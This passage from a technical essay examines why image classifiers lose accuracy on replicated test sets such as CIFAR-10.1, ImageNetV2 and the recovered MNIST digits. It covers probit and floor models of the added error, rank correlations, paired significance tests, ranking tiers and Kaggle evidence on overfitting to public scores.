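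A cruder fit to 66 ImageNet classifiers, made of two straight pieces on the ordinary accuracy scale, accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The probit line accounted for 99.8%, and a single straight line on the ordinary scale for 98.8%. The comparison slightly favors the two-piece fit because one can choose where it bends. Still, the ImageNet scores alone can't establish that the relationship follows the normal curve.

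*Accuracy on the Line* derives a probit line from yet another starting point. There are two classes, and the images of each form a round, normally distributed cloud in a space with many dimensions. A classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. Its probit accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Now multiply the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also move the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the one that matters to the classifier, so the random movement has almost no effect, and

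$$z_\text{new} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z_\text{orig}.$$

This line has a slope but no offset, so every classifier would keep the same fraction of its probit accuracy. In the difficulty model with $u = 1$, every classifier instead loses the same amount. The CIFAR-10 results are closer to an equal loss. AlexNet kept 54% of its probit accuracy and the PyramidNet 79%, while their losses were 0.42 and 0.45. The comparison is a little unfair because the model behind this line has only two classes, so guessing scores 50%. *Accuracy on the Line* presents that model as a simple setting that isn't meant to capture real images.

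A more serious problem for the difficulty model is that it gives each image the same difficulty for all classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* also tested networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, enlarging the CIFAR-10 images and restricting the networks' answers to the ten classes. These networks lost some accuracy on the new images, but less than CIFAR-10-trained networks with the same accuracy on the original test set. If difficulty depended only on the images, both groups would have fallen on the same line. Part of the added difficulty, though not all of it, therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which makes a network slightly better suited to the original test images than to the new ones.

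### A floor under the new error

The third possibility is that some of the new images are impossible to get right, because their labels are wrong or because the picture doesn't show enough to decide. Let $f$ be the share of such images, and suppose that every classifier fails on all of them. On the remaining images, let the error be $r$ times the original error. Then

$$e_\text{new} = f + (1-f)\,r\,e_\text{orig}, \qquad \text{ratio} = (1-f)\,r + \frac{f}{e_\text{orig}}.$$

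The second term grows without limit as the original error shrinks. A classifier with zero error on the old set would still have an error of $f$ on the new one, whereas under the other two explanations its new error would also be zero.

A floor alone can't explain the CIFAR-10 results. If the other images were no harder than the original ones, $r$ would be 1 and the accuracy drop would be $f(1-e_\text{orig})$, which is largest for the best classifiers. But the best classifiers lost the fewest points. A floor combined with harder images is more plausible, and it gives a straight line with an offset, like the line fitted to the CIFAR-10 errors, whose offset is 3.5%.

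That offset is not a reliable estimate of the share of impossible images, though. The PyramidNet's new error was 4.5%. If 3.5% came from impossible images, it would have mislabelled about 1% of the others, which is less than its 1.6% error on the original set. Unless the remaining images were easier for it than the original ones, the share of impossible images can be at most about 3%, or 60 of the 2,021 images. Allowing for sampling error in the new score raises the limit to about 4%. In general, the share of impossible images can't exceed the lowest new error that any model achieves.

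Recht and colleagues looked for such images in 2018 by inspecting the ones that most of their classifiers got wrong, including some that all of them got wrong. They found all of the new images recognizable to people, but later acknowledged that they were judging a test set they had built themselves.

The other CIFAR-10 replication, CIFAR-10.2, may be different. *Deephys* (2023), which compares what individual parts of a network respond to on different datasets, reports many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2. These two kinds of image affect the error ratio differently, because a better classifier can learn to recognize a difficult image but will still be marked wrong on a mislabelled one, perhaps more consistently.

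### Data that would separate the three

An equal probit shift and a small floor give similar forecasts within the range of the published CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table compares them with a constant ratio. The last row is for a classifier better than any in the 2019 study.

| Classifier | Original error | Measured new error | Constant ratio of 2.3 | Probit shift of 0.43 | 3% floor, ratio of 1.6 on the rest |
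|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18.0% | 31.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| VGG, 15 layers | 7.0% | 15.1% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Wide ResNet with Cutout | 3.0% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| A better classifier | 0.5% | | 1.2% | 1.6% | 3.8% |

AlexNet alone is enough to reject the constant ratio. Very accurate classifiers would provide the most useful evidence for separating the floor from the shift. At an original error of 0.5%, the floor predicts about 76 mistakes on CIFAR-10.1 and the shift about 32, a difference far too large to be chance. Such classifiers are usually trained on extra images first, which could confound the comparison. But *Accuracy on the Line* found that networks trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so classifiers trained this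 way should be usable for this test.

Very weak classifiers also help distinguish an equal probit shift from a constant ratio or a floor. Under a constant ratio, the accuracy drop keeps growing as the original error grows. With a floor, it also changes steadily in one direction. Under an equal probit shift, the drop is largest for classifiers that are right about half the time and shrinks on both sides. ImageNet shows this last pattern. The drop was 10.7 points for PNASNet (83% original accuracy), 12.5 for AlexNet (57%), 11.0 for the best version of Fisher vectors (35%) and 6.2 for the worst (21%). However, the evidence at the low end comes from just three versions of one old method, and a floor of a few percent could still exist alongside the shift.

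An analyst who has each classifier's saved answers can use half of the classifiers to sort the new images into an easier and a harder group, then plot the other half's error on the harder group against their error on the easier one. Using the same classifiers for both steps would put images into the harder group partly because those classifiers happened to fail on them. Under the mixture, the points fall on a straight line through zero, since every classifier errs $\kappa$ times as often on the hard images. Under the normal curve, the points bend down towards zero, and the ratio of harder-group error to easier-group error grows as classifiers improve. If there is a floor, the error on the harder group levels off above zero.

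Classifiers' answers can also help reveal wrong labels. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat", good classifiers should agree on "dog", whereas their wrong answers on an image that is merely hard should be more scattered. But classifiers that share a weakness can also agree on a wrong answer, so people have to label the images themselves, without seeing the existing labels or the classifiers' answers. Removing the images that they can't identify or that carry the wrong label, from both test sets and by the same rule, should eliminate an error floor, but a difference in difficulty would remain.

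## Checking whether the ranking survives

Better networks tend to have higher error ratios, but this needn't change their order. Listing the models by original error and again by new error shows how many places each one moved. A rank correlation summarizes the moves in one number. The last step, which papers most often skip, is to determine which moves are bigger than chance would produce.

### Two rank correlations

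Spearman's correlation uses the distance each model moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $m$ models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation uses pairs of models. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both test sets and $D$ pairs have swapped, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Both are 1 when the orders are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the calculation of Spearman's version for the ten models with the lowest errors on the original test set in the 2018 CIFAR-10 study, ranked only against each other.

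| Model | Original error | New error | Original rank | New rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9% | 7.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shake-Shake, 96 channels | 2.9% | 8.1% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Shake-Shake, 64 channels | 3.0% | 8.6% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Wide ResNet with Cutout | 3.0% | 8.0% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ShakeDrop | 3.1% | 7.7% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Shake-Shake, 32 channels | 3.4% | 10.2% | 6 | 8 | 4 |
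| DARC | 3.4% | 10.5% | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| ResNeXt, narrower version | 3.6% | 10.4% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| PyramidNet | 3.7% | 9.5% | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| ResNeXt, wider version | 3.8% | 10.0% | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 50, so $\rho = 1 - 300/990$, or 0.70. Of the 45 pairs, 12 have swapped, so $\tau = (33-12)/45$, or 0.47.

The same calculation for all 30 models makes the ranking look much more stable. Eight models keep their rank, and the largest move is DARC's, from 7th to 11th. The 15-layer VGG network and the 32-layer ResNet tie on the new images, so each gets rank 21.5. The squared rank differences add up to 99.5, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Kendall's correlation is 0.89, with 24 of the 435 pairs swapped.

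Kendall's version is easier to interpret, because the share of pairs that swap is $(1-\tau)/2$ when there are no ties. Neither version gives more weight to swaps at the top of the list than to swaps at the bottom. A weighted version of Kendall's correlation is more suitable if the only goal is to pick the best model, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports one alongside Spearman's when it ranks image classifiers.

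### Why a wide range of models flatters the correlation

Half of the 24 swaps are between two of the ten best models, although such pairs make up only about a tenth of all pairs. Most of the other pairs were never likely to swap. For example, AlexNet's original error is six times that of the best Shake-Shake network, so any sensible test set will put them in the same order. Pairs like this still count as evidence that the two rankings agree.

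If we split the 30 models into three groups of ten by original error and shuffle each group at random, the new ranking contains no information about which model in a group is best. Spearman's correlation over all 30 models still averages 0.89, and Kendall's 0.69. A Spearman correlation of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a test set that only separates good, mediocre and poor models.

The same thing happens on ImageNet. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* ranks twelve models, and Spearman's correlation between their ranks on the original images and on ImageNetV2 is 0.92. But among the four models with original accuracies between 72.8% and 73.2%, the correlation is -0.4. One of them, Barlow Twins, drops from 4th to 7th, although the four models' accuracies on the new images range only from 59.6% to 59.8%, a difference of about 20 images out of 10,000.

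A perfect rank correlation can be easy to get when the models differ widely in accuracy. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) retrained nine network designs on a very different dataset and found the same order as on ImageNet, but the designs' ImageNet accuracies range from 57% to 85%. A report of a rank correlation should always include the range of accuracies, and preferably a second correlation for just the models that a reader might choose between.

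### Comparing two models on the same images

Models with similar error rates can swap ranks on a new test set because each test set is a sample. Suppose two networks would misclassify 8.0% and 8.2% of an endless supply of new images. On 2,021 images, the expected gap is about four mistakes. If the networks share half of their mistakes, chance typically shifts that gap by about 13 mistakes, so the worse network will come out ahead more than a third of the time.

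How far chance moves the gap depends on how often the two models disagree. Yadav and Bottou set out the calculation in their MNIST study. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that the first model gets wrong and the second gets right, and $n_{21}$ the number for which the reverse is true. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between the error rates $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

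$$\nu_1 - \nu_2 = \frac{n_{12}-n_{21}}{n}.$$

If the models are equally good, each disputed image is like a coin toss that decides which of them made the mistake. After $n_{12}+n_{21}$ tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}$. The first model is therefore worse, with 95% confidence, when

$$n_{12}-n_{21} \ge z\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}},$$

where $z$ is about 1.64 (Yadav and Bottou round it to 1.7).

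In one example, the first model gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong and the second gets 170 wrong. The first model alone misses 40 images, and the second alone misses 10, so 50 images are missed by only one model. The difference of 30 errors has a standard deviation of about the square root of 50, or 7.1, so the second model leads by 4.2 standard deviations.

A lead that large also stays significant after many comparisons. A researcher who makes $K$ comparisons can guard against lucky results by requiring each one to pass at a level of 5% divided by $K$, called the Bonferroni correction. In the example, the second model's lead passes for up to 4,545 comparisons using the normal approximation, or about 4,190 using an exact coin-toss calculation. Separate intervals for each model's error rate fail to distinguish the models much sooner. After 50 experiments, the corrected interval for the first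 model is 2% give or take 0.5 points, which includes the second model's 1.7%.

This helps explain how researchers can still use an old test set to identify the better of two models long after its error rates have become unreliable. But the figure of 4,545 is too optimistic for a real benchmark, because the correction assumes that someone listed all the comparisons before making any of them, whereas researchers choose their next model after seeing the last score.

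Yadav and Bottou also remark that four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to show that one model is worse. This is true only if the other model correctly classifies every image that exactly one of them gets wrong. Even then, if the two models were equally good, a given model would make all four mistakes one time in 16, or 6%, so an exact test at the 5% level would require five.

Papers seldom publish $n_{12}$ and $n_{21}$, but their sum can't exceed the total number of errors the two models make. A lead that passes the test with that total under the square root will therefore pass however much the errors overlap. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, use similar limits in a Bayesian version of the test. They assume a plausible share of images that both models get right, adjust it if the two accuracies make it impossible, and calculate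 the probability that the second-ranked model is really at least as good as the winner.

### How many swaps to expect by chance

The paired comparison covers only two models at a time. To test a whole ranking, an analyst can simulate the results expected if the models' true order were the same on both test sets. The simulation requires every model's saved predictions and a smooth curve fitted to the errors, such as the logarithmic one.

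1. Resample the original images with replacement, using the same draws for all models, and compute each model's original error. This allows for luck in the original scores.
2. Use the fitted curve to turn each of these errors into a predicted new error. The curve always rises, so it leaves the order alone.
3. Resample the new images in the same way. For each model, subtract its actual new error from its resampled one, and add the difference to the prediction. This allows for luck in the new scores.
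4. Rank the models by the result and count the pairs that have swapped relative to the published original ranking.
5. Repeat 10,000 times, and see where the actual number of swaps falls among the simulated ones.

The average count doesn't need a simulation, because it is the sum of the swap probabilities of all the pairs. For two models with an original gap of $g$, the probability is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-b\,g}{\sqrt{b^2 D_1/n_1 + D_2/n_2}}\right),$$

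where $b$ is the slope of the curve near those two models, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the original and new test sets, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the shares of images in each that exactly one of the models gets wrong.

The published CIFAR-10 tables don't give $D_1$ and $D_2$, but if any two models share half of their mistakes, $D_1$ and $D_2$ can both be replaced by the pair's average error. Near the top of the table, $b$ is about 2. Under this assumption, two models that were 0.1 points apart on the original images have a 40% chance of swapping ranks, and two that were 0.5 points apart have a 10% chance.

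Adding up the probabilities for the ten best models gives about 9 expected swaps, compared with the 12 that occurred. For all 30 models, the sum is about 20, compared with 24. That sum would be about 16 if the models shared two thirds of their mistakes and 23 if they shared one third. The number of swaps in a single simulated ranking would differ from the average by about four if the pairs were independent, and by more in practice, because one unlucky model swaps with several neighbours at once. Chance alone can therefore account for nearly all of the reshuffling on CIFAR-10.1. A few of the changes could be real, but the number of swaps is no evidence of them.

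A direct way to look for real changes is to require a swapped pair to pass the paired test twice, with one model significantly ahead on the original images and the other significantly ahead on the new ones. If models share half of their mistakes, none of the 24 swapped pairs passes both times. The closest is DARC and the PyramidNet in the table. DARC was ahead by about 30 original images, where it needed 31, and behind by about 20 new ones, where the PyramidNet needed 23. On the version of the new test set with equal-sized classes, DARC is only about 12 images behind. DARC fell four places on the new test set, but the four models that overtook it did so by only about 2, 4, 10 and 20 images.

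*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) uses a similar approach to test whether classifiers rank differently on an especially hard combination of labels than on all 64 combinations. It considers only pairs of classifiers in which one has a reliable lead, 127 pairs on one set of images and 79 on another, and finds no reversal larger than the margin it requires. Five of these pairs did change order by more than 0.02, so a plain list of rank changes would have suggested reversals that the test rejected.

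### The lost MNIST digits

No statistical test can rule out that the builders of CIFAR-10.1 chose harder images. On MNIST, Yadav and Bottou avoided most of this problem by recovering the test digits that its makers had left out. The original scans still existed in a large collection from NIST, the US standards institute, but the exact procedure for turning them into MNIST images had been lost.

Two paragraphs in a 1994 paper describe the procedure. They state which writers' digits went into the training and test sets, and that each digit was shrunk to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then centred by its centre of gravity in a 28 by 28 frame. They don't specify how to crop or shrink the scans, or how to round the centre of gravity. Following the description literally produces a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few.

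Yadav and Bottou started from these paragraphs and from an unusual shrinking routine that survived in old software. Their first images behaved like MNIST in experiments, but the researchers couldn't match individual digits. They then compared the lightest zero in each collection and adjusted the routine until the grey pixels along the edges of the two zeros agreed. After that, they could pair the images across the full collections with an algorithm that minimizes the total distance between paired images. They used the worst pairs to decide what to fix next. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed.

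They tuned the procedure only on training images. In the fifth version, all but 147 of the 60,000 training digits lined up without a one-pixel shift. They then applied the procedure to the rest of the test scans to produce the 50,000 lost digits.

A reconstruction could still be slightly harder to read than the original, which would raise the error ratio. Yadav and Bottou checked for this by also reconstructing the 10,000 test digits that were already public. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the originals and 0.81% of the reconstructions, so its error ratio of about 1.3 on the lost digits doesn't come from faulty image processing.

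The two sets of digits don't match perfectly, though, because the standard 10,000 test digits are not a random sample of the full 60,000. The first half of the standard test set appears to be a random selection of digits written by 250 high school students, but the second half is a consecutive run from the Census Bureau files.

The simplest model in the study, k-nearest neighbours, labels a digit by a vote among the $k$ most similar training digits. The study also covers plain neural networks with one hidden layer, several convolutional networks, and support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The table lists the best or most representative model of each kind. The four entries that the study labels TFKR-a to TFKR-d come from a public collection of MNIST models.

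| Model | Error on standard 10,000 | Error on lost 50,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.3 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 1.2 |
| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% | 1.2 |
| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% | 1.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 1.3 |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% | 1.1 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 1.2 |
| One hidden layer, 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% | 1.3 |
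| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 1.1 |

Only two of the 45 pairs of models change order, so Kendall's correlation is 0.91 and Spearman's is 0.98. A wide range of error rates tends to raise these correlations, and here the worst model makes twelve times as many mistakes as the best.

TFKR-b's swap with LeNet-5 is more convincing than ResNet-18's with VGG-11. ResNet-18 overtook VGG-11 by about 10 images out of 50,000, which is very weak evidence that it is better. TFKR-b overtook LeNet-5 by about 55. Together they made about 1,025 mistakes on the lost digits, so a lead of 53 would pass the test even if they had no mistakes in common. TFKR-b is therefore probably the better model. But LeNet-5 led by only about four images on the standard digits, so the larger test set broke a near tie rather than overturning an established result.

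Researchers also use test scores to choose a model's settings, and Yadav and Bottou checked whether the settings that were best on the standard digits were also best on the lost ones. The best number of neighbours for k-nearest neighbours stayed the same, as did the best two settings for the support vector machine. For networks with one hidden layer, the best size changed from 700 units to 1,100, but 700 units did practically as well on the lost digits. All sizes from 300 to 1,100 had performed almost equally well, and a paired test on the standard digits had found no significant difference between them.

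### The Cutout case

Sometimes a small difference on the old test set becomes a large one on the new set. Recht and colleagues point out that adding Cutout to the 64-channel Shake-Shake network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the original CIFAR-10 test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. If the larger gain is real, the old test set badly understated how much Cutout helps.

On the original test set, the network trained with Cutout classifies 12 more images correctly than the one trained without it. If the two networks share half of their mistakes, exactly one of them is right on about 300 images, and a lead would have to be at least 28 images to be statistically significant. The original test set therefore can't show whether Cutout helped this network. Recht and colleagues also retrained the Cutout version on five reshuffled splits of the data, and its accuracy ranged from 97.16%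 to 97.40%, a spread twice as large as the apparent gain.

On the new images, the Cutout network classifies about 31 more images correctly than the other network, and the two make about 315 mistakes in total. A gain of 30 would be enough even in the worst case, where the networks share no mistakes. By the Bayesian method of Christodoulou and colleagues, the probability that the Cutout network is no better on images like these is about 4% in that case and under 1% if the networks share half of their mistakes.

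The gain on the new set passes the test, but the more interesting claim is that Cutout helps more on new images than its old score suggested. Near the top of the table, one point of original error corresponds to about two points of new error, so the 0.12-point gain should have become about 0.24 points, or 5 images. The actual gain was 26 images more than that. Allowing for noise in both test sets, and again assuming that half of the mistakes are shared, this excess is about 1.8 standard deviations. That would be modest evidence if the comparison had been planned in advance, but Recht and colleagues picked it from a table of 30 models because it was striking. On the version of the new set with equal classes, the gain shrinks to 24 images, which is significant only if the networks share a fair number of mistakes.

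Cutout's effect on the Wide ResNet is better established and less surprising. The gains on both test sets pass the paired test however large the overlap, and the gain on the new images is about what the fitted curve predicts from the gain on the original ones. Most likely, Cutout helps both networks, and the Shake-Shake network's score on the original test set was somewhat low by chance.

### A reversal that chance can't explain

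Some models with similar accuracy change places for a real reason. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set and accepted any valid label for an image that shows several objects. They scored ten models with the old and new labels on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The top two and bottom three models kept their places, but the middle five, which were within 2.2 points of each other under the old labels, changed order. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.92 for all ten models but only 0.3 for the middle five.

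Two of those five are DINOv3, which the study groups with the supervised models, and SigLIP2, which learned from pictures paired with text. DINOv3 was ahead by about 320 images under the old labels and behind by about 360 under the new ones. Even if the two models never made the same mistake, a lead of 190 images would have been significant under the old labels and 180 under the new ones. Both leads are therefore real, and the order depends on which labels count as correct. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised the scores of the models trained with text by 2 to 6 points but those of the supervised models by at most 1.2, presumably because the supervised models had learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits.

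Corrected labels don't always disturb a ranking this much. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored 103 classifiers on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Kendall's correlation between the old and corrected rankings was 0.90, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.92. With that many models, about 260 pairs still swapped order. Guo also scored the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet under a stricter rule, which accepts only classes people had found in the image. The correlation there was 0.93, and no top-ten model moved more than two places.

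### When to report tiers

A numbered list implies that each model is better than the next one down. When the paired test can't tell neighbouring models apart, reporting tiers is more honest. A tier is a group of models that the data can't separate from the best model in the group.

Comparing the best CIFAR-10 model, Shake-Shake with Cutout, with each of the other nine in the top ten takes nine tests, and the Bonferroni correction for these raises $z$ to about 2.5. If models share half of their mistakes, the leader must be ahead by about 45 images on the original test set and 32 on the new one for the difference to be statistically significant.

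On the original images, four models trail the leader by less than that, and the next one, the 32-channel Shake-Shake network, trails by about 50 images. On the new images, the same four models are still close enough, and the next one, the PyramidNet, trails by about 50. The top tier therefore has the same five members on both test sets, although their order changed. The 64-channel Shake-Shake network barely stays in the tier, since it trails by 31 images on the new set and 32 would have excluded it.

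Grouping models into tiers is awkward because model A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while A is clearly better than C. Starting each tier from its best model settles where the boundaries go, but a model just below a boundary may be indistinguishable from most of the tier above. An alternative is to resample the test images repeatedly and give each model the range that covers the middle 95% of its ranks. If that range is wide, the model's exact rank means little.

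Individual ranks are reliable when the models are far apart in accuracy or the test set is large enough to separate models with adjacent ranks. Many published comparisons meet neither condition. Christodoulou and colleagues examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference, where the median test set for classification had 500 images and the median difference in accuracy was one percentage point, or five images. In 86% of the classification papers they could analyse, the probability that the first-ranked method was no better than the second was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%. They estimate that establishing a one-point lead takes at least 4,000 images.

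Those probabilities account only for chance in which images ended up in the test set. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between training runs of the same method and finds that false claims of superiority become much more likely. Anyone sorting designs, rather than particular trained networks, into tiers should therefore use the differences that remain after averaging over several training runs of each design.

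## Finding out where the added error comes from

Models mostly keep their ranking on a new test set, but their error rates rise, typically doubling on CIFAR-10. The old scores may have been too good, the new images may be harder, or one of the two test sets may be unrepresentative by chance. Recht and colleagues begin by dividing the gap between the old and new error rates into three parts, one for each possible cause.

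### Three parts of the difference

Write $e_\text{orig}$ and $e_\text{new}$ for a model's error on the two test sets. Now imagine an endless supply of images from the original source, and another from the new source, and call the model's errors on them $E_\text{orig}$ and $E_\text{new}$. Then

$$e_\text{new}-e_\text{orig} = \underbrace{(E_\text{orig}-e_\text{orig})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(E_\text{new}-E_\text{orig})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(e_\text{new}-E_\text{new})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

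The equation is always true, because $E_\text{orig}$ and $E_\text{new}$ cancel. The difficulty is that nobody can observe either of them.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score understates the model's error on other images from the same source. If nobody used the test set to choose the model, this gap is due only to chance. Tuning on the test set makes it larger. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new image sources, in the images or their labels. Sampling error comes from chance in which new images the builder drew.

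Sampling error is the easiest part to put a bound on. The 15-layer VGG network has an error of 15.1% on CIFAR-10.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.6% to 16.8%, so sampling error in the new test set probably explains less than 2 of the 8.1 percentage points of accuracy it lost. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so even a 99.99% interval extends at most 2 points either way, while the average model lost 11.8 points.

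If sampling error were the only cause, the ratios would be close to 1, and only models with similar scores would swap ranks. The ratios might still all fall on the same side of 1, since every model is tested on the same images. Harder images would raise every model's error, including that of old methods that few people had tuned, and would leave most of the ranking unchanged. Overfitting would produce the highest ratios in the most heavily tuned models, and models that owed their rank to tuning would drop in the ranking.

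A ratio that rises with accuracy fits both of the larger causes. Overfitting would produce it if the best models had been tuned the most, and so would new images that are harder for every model by the same amount on the probit scale. Older methods give better evidence for distinguishing the two. Random features, which predate the long competition among deep networks on CIFAR-10, lost 12 to 15 points and nearly doubled their errors, which tuning is unlikely to explain.

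### What a slope above 1 excludes

Later models have been through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. Suppose three successive models score 90%, 95% and 97%, but tuning accounts for 1, 3 and 4 points of those scores. Their accuracies on other images from the same source are then 89%, 92% and 93%. From the first model to the third, the test score rises by 7 points but accuracy on the other images rises by only 4, so a plot of new accuracy against old has a slope of about 0.6. In the extreme case, accuracy on the other images stops improving and the slope falls to zero.

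Recht and colleagues found slopes well above that, 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (interval 1.07 to 1.19). But inflating all the old scores equally would not change the slope, because every point in the plot would move sideways by the same amount.

The slope is also an insensitive test for ordinary diminishing returns, because harder images raise it and overfitting lowers it. An equal probit shift of 0.43 for every model roughly fits the CIFAR-10 results. It turns an original error of 18% into 31.4% and an original error of 3% into 7.3%, which gives a slope of 1.6 without any overfitting. If the better model's real error were 4% and tuning had made it look like 3%, its new error would be 9.3% and the slope would still be about 1.5. For the slope to fall to 1, tuning would have to make a real error of 8% look like 3%.

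So the slope rules out massive overfitting on CIFAR-10, but an inflation of one point could easily go undetected, and for this model that is a quarter of its real error. The probit scale gives a sharper test, because images that are harder but equally varied should produce a slope of exactly 1. The fitted slope is 0.95 on both benchmarks. A slope below 1 could reflect a little overfitting among the best models, but more varied images in the new test set would also lower it.

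### Looking for overfitting on CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 that required training new networks. In two of these, they looked for signs that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images.

Recht and colleagues first retrained a 16-layer VGG network with different settings. If its designers had picked settings that happened to suit the old images, other settings should do better on the new ones. The researchers tried seven learning rates, five levels of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and five strengths of weight decay (which keeps the network's adjustable numbers small). The best setting raised accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%, or about 12 images. That gain is probably an overestimate, because they picked the setting by its score on the new test set. The experiment didn't change the network's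 design, so it couldn't reveal any overfitting there.

Cross-validation tests whether a classifier's design suits the original 10,000 test images better than other images from the same collection. The researchers divided the 50,000 training images into five equal parts. In each of five rounds, they tested on one part and trained on the other four plus the original test images. If the design suited the original test images unusually well, it should do worse on these five parts.

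| Network | Average accuracy over the five rounds | Accuracy on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.3% | 93.0% |

All three averaged slightly higher than they scored on the original test set. This is better evidence against a uniform inflation than the slope is, because any advantage that every model had on those particular 10,000 images should have disappeared in the other rounds. It isn't conclusive, because the experiment covers only three designs. Researchers have also always had the training images, and often set some of them aside to choose settings, so a design could have come to suit the whole collection of 60,000.

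### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The cleanest way to measure an adaptivity gap is to split a test set at random and let people tune their models on only one part. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, does this routinely. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples are public and which are private. They see only their public score until the deadline, and then the private score decides the winner. When the split is random, there is no distribution gap, so any difference between the two scores comes from adaptivity or chance.

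Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Plain accuracy was the score in 34 of them. For each of these 34, they plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. The fitted line lay close to the diagonal in all but one competition, whose split wasn't random.

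Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so they repeated the comparison with only the top tenth. The public scores were noticeably too high in only one of the four largest competitions, an insurance company's contest to predict customers' purchases. The difference was about one percentage point at an accuracy of around 55%, which gives an error ratio of 46/45, or 1.02. In a speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher.

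Roelofs and colleagues also found weaker signs of overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of its mistakes would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the four competitions, improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as we would expect from overfitting. But the insurance contest had 198,856 test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. Many submissions also came from the same standard software, so they aren't independent evidence.

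Five of the 34 competitions had large average gaps, and all five had problems with their test data. One had the faulty split, one used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had between 90 and 209 examples in the public or private part of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The original CIFAR-10 test set just meets that minimum.

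Kaggle differs from a research benchmark in ways that could make overfitting rarer. Researchers have worked on CIFAR-10 for far longer than any competition lasts, and Kaggle entrants know that a hidden score will decide the prize. The lost MNIST digits offer a closer comparison because they come from the same source as a test set that researchers had reused for about 25 years. Errors on them were only 10% to 40% higher. In both cases, error grew far less than on CIFAR-10.1, where it doubled.

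Entrants can still overfit the public score if they tune for it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and the plot of that score had a sharp peak that the private plot lacked. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past competitions, ranks them by private score because submissions sometimes overfit the public one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, plots the competitions with the largest average differences between the two scores. Because the plot includes only the extremes, it shows that large gaps occur but gives little evidence of how common they are.

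### Harder or different

If overfitting explains little of the added error on CIFAR-10.1, most of it must come from the images or their labels. The known differences between the old and new test sets explain only a small part. Near-duplicates of training images, which make up 8% of the original test set, account for about 0.6 of the VGG network's 8.1 points, and the shortage of ships accounts for about 0.3 points for weaker models. Adding the half point from retuning still leaves more than 6 points unexplained.

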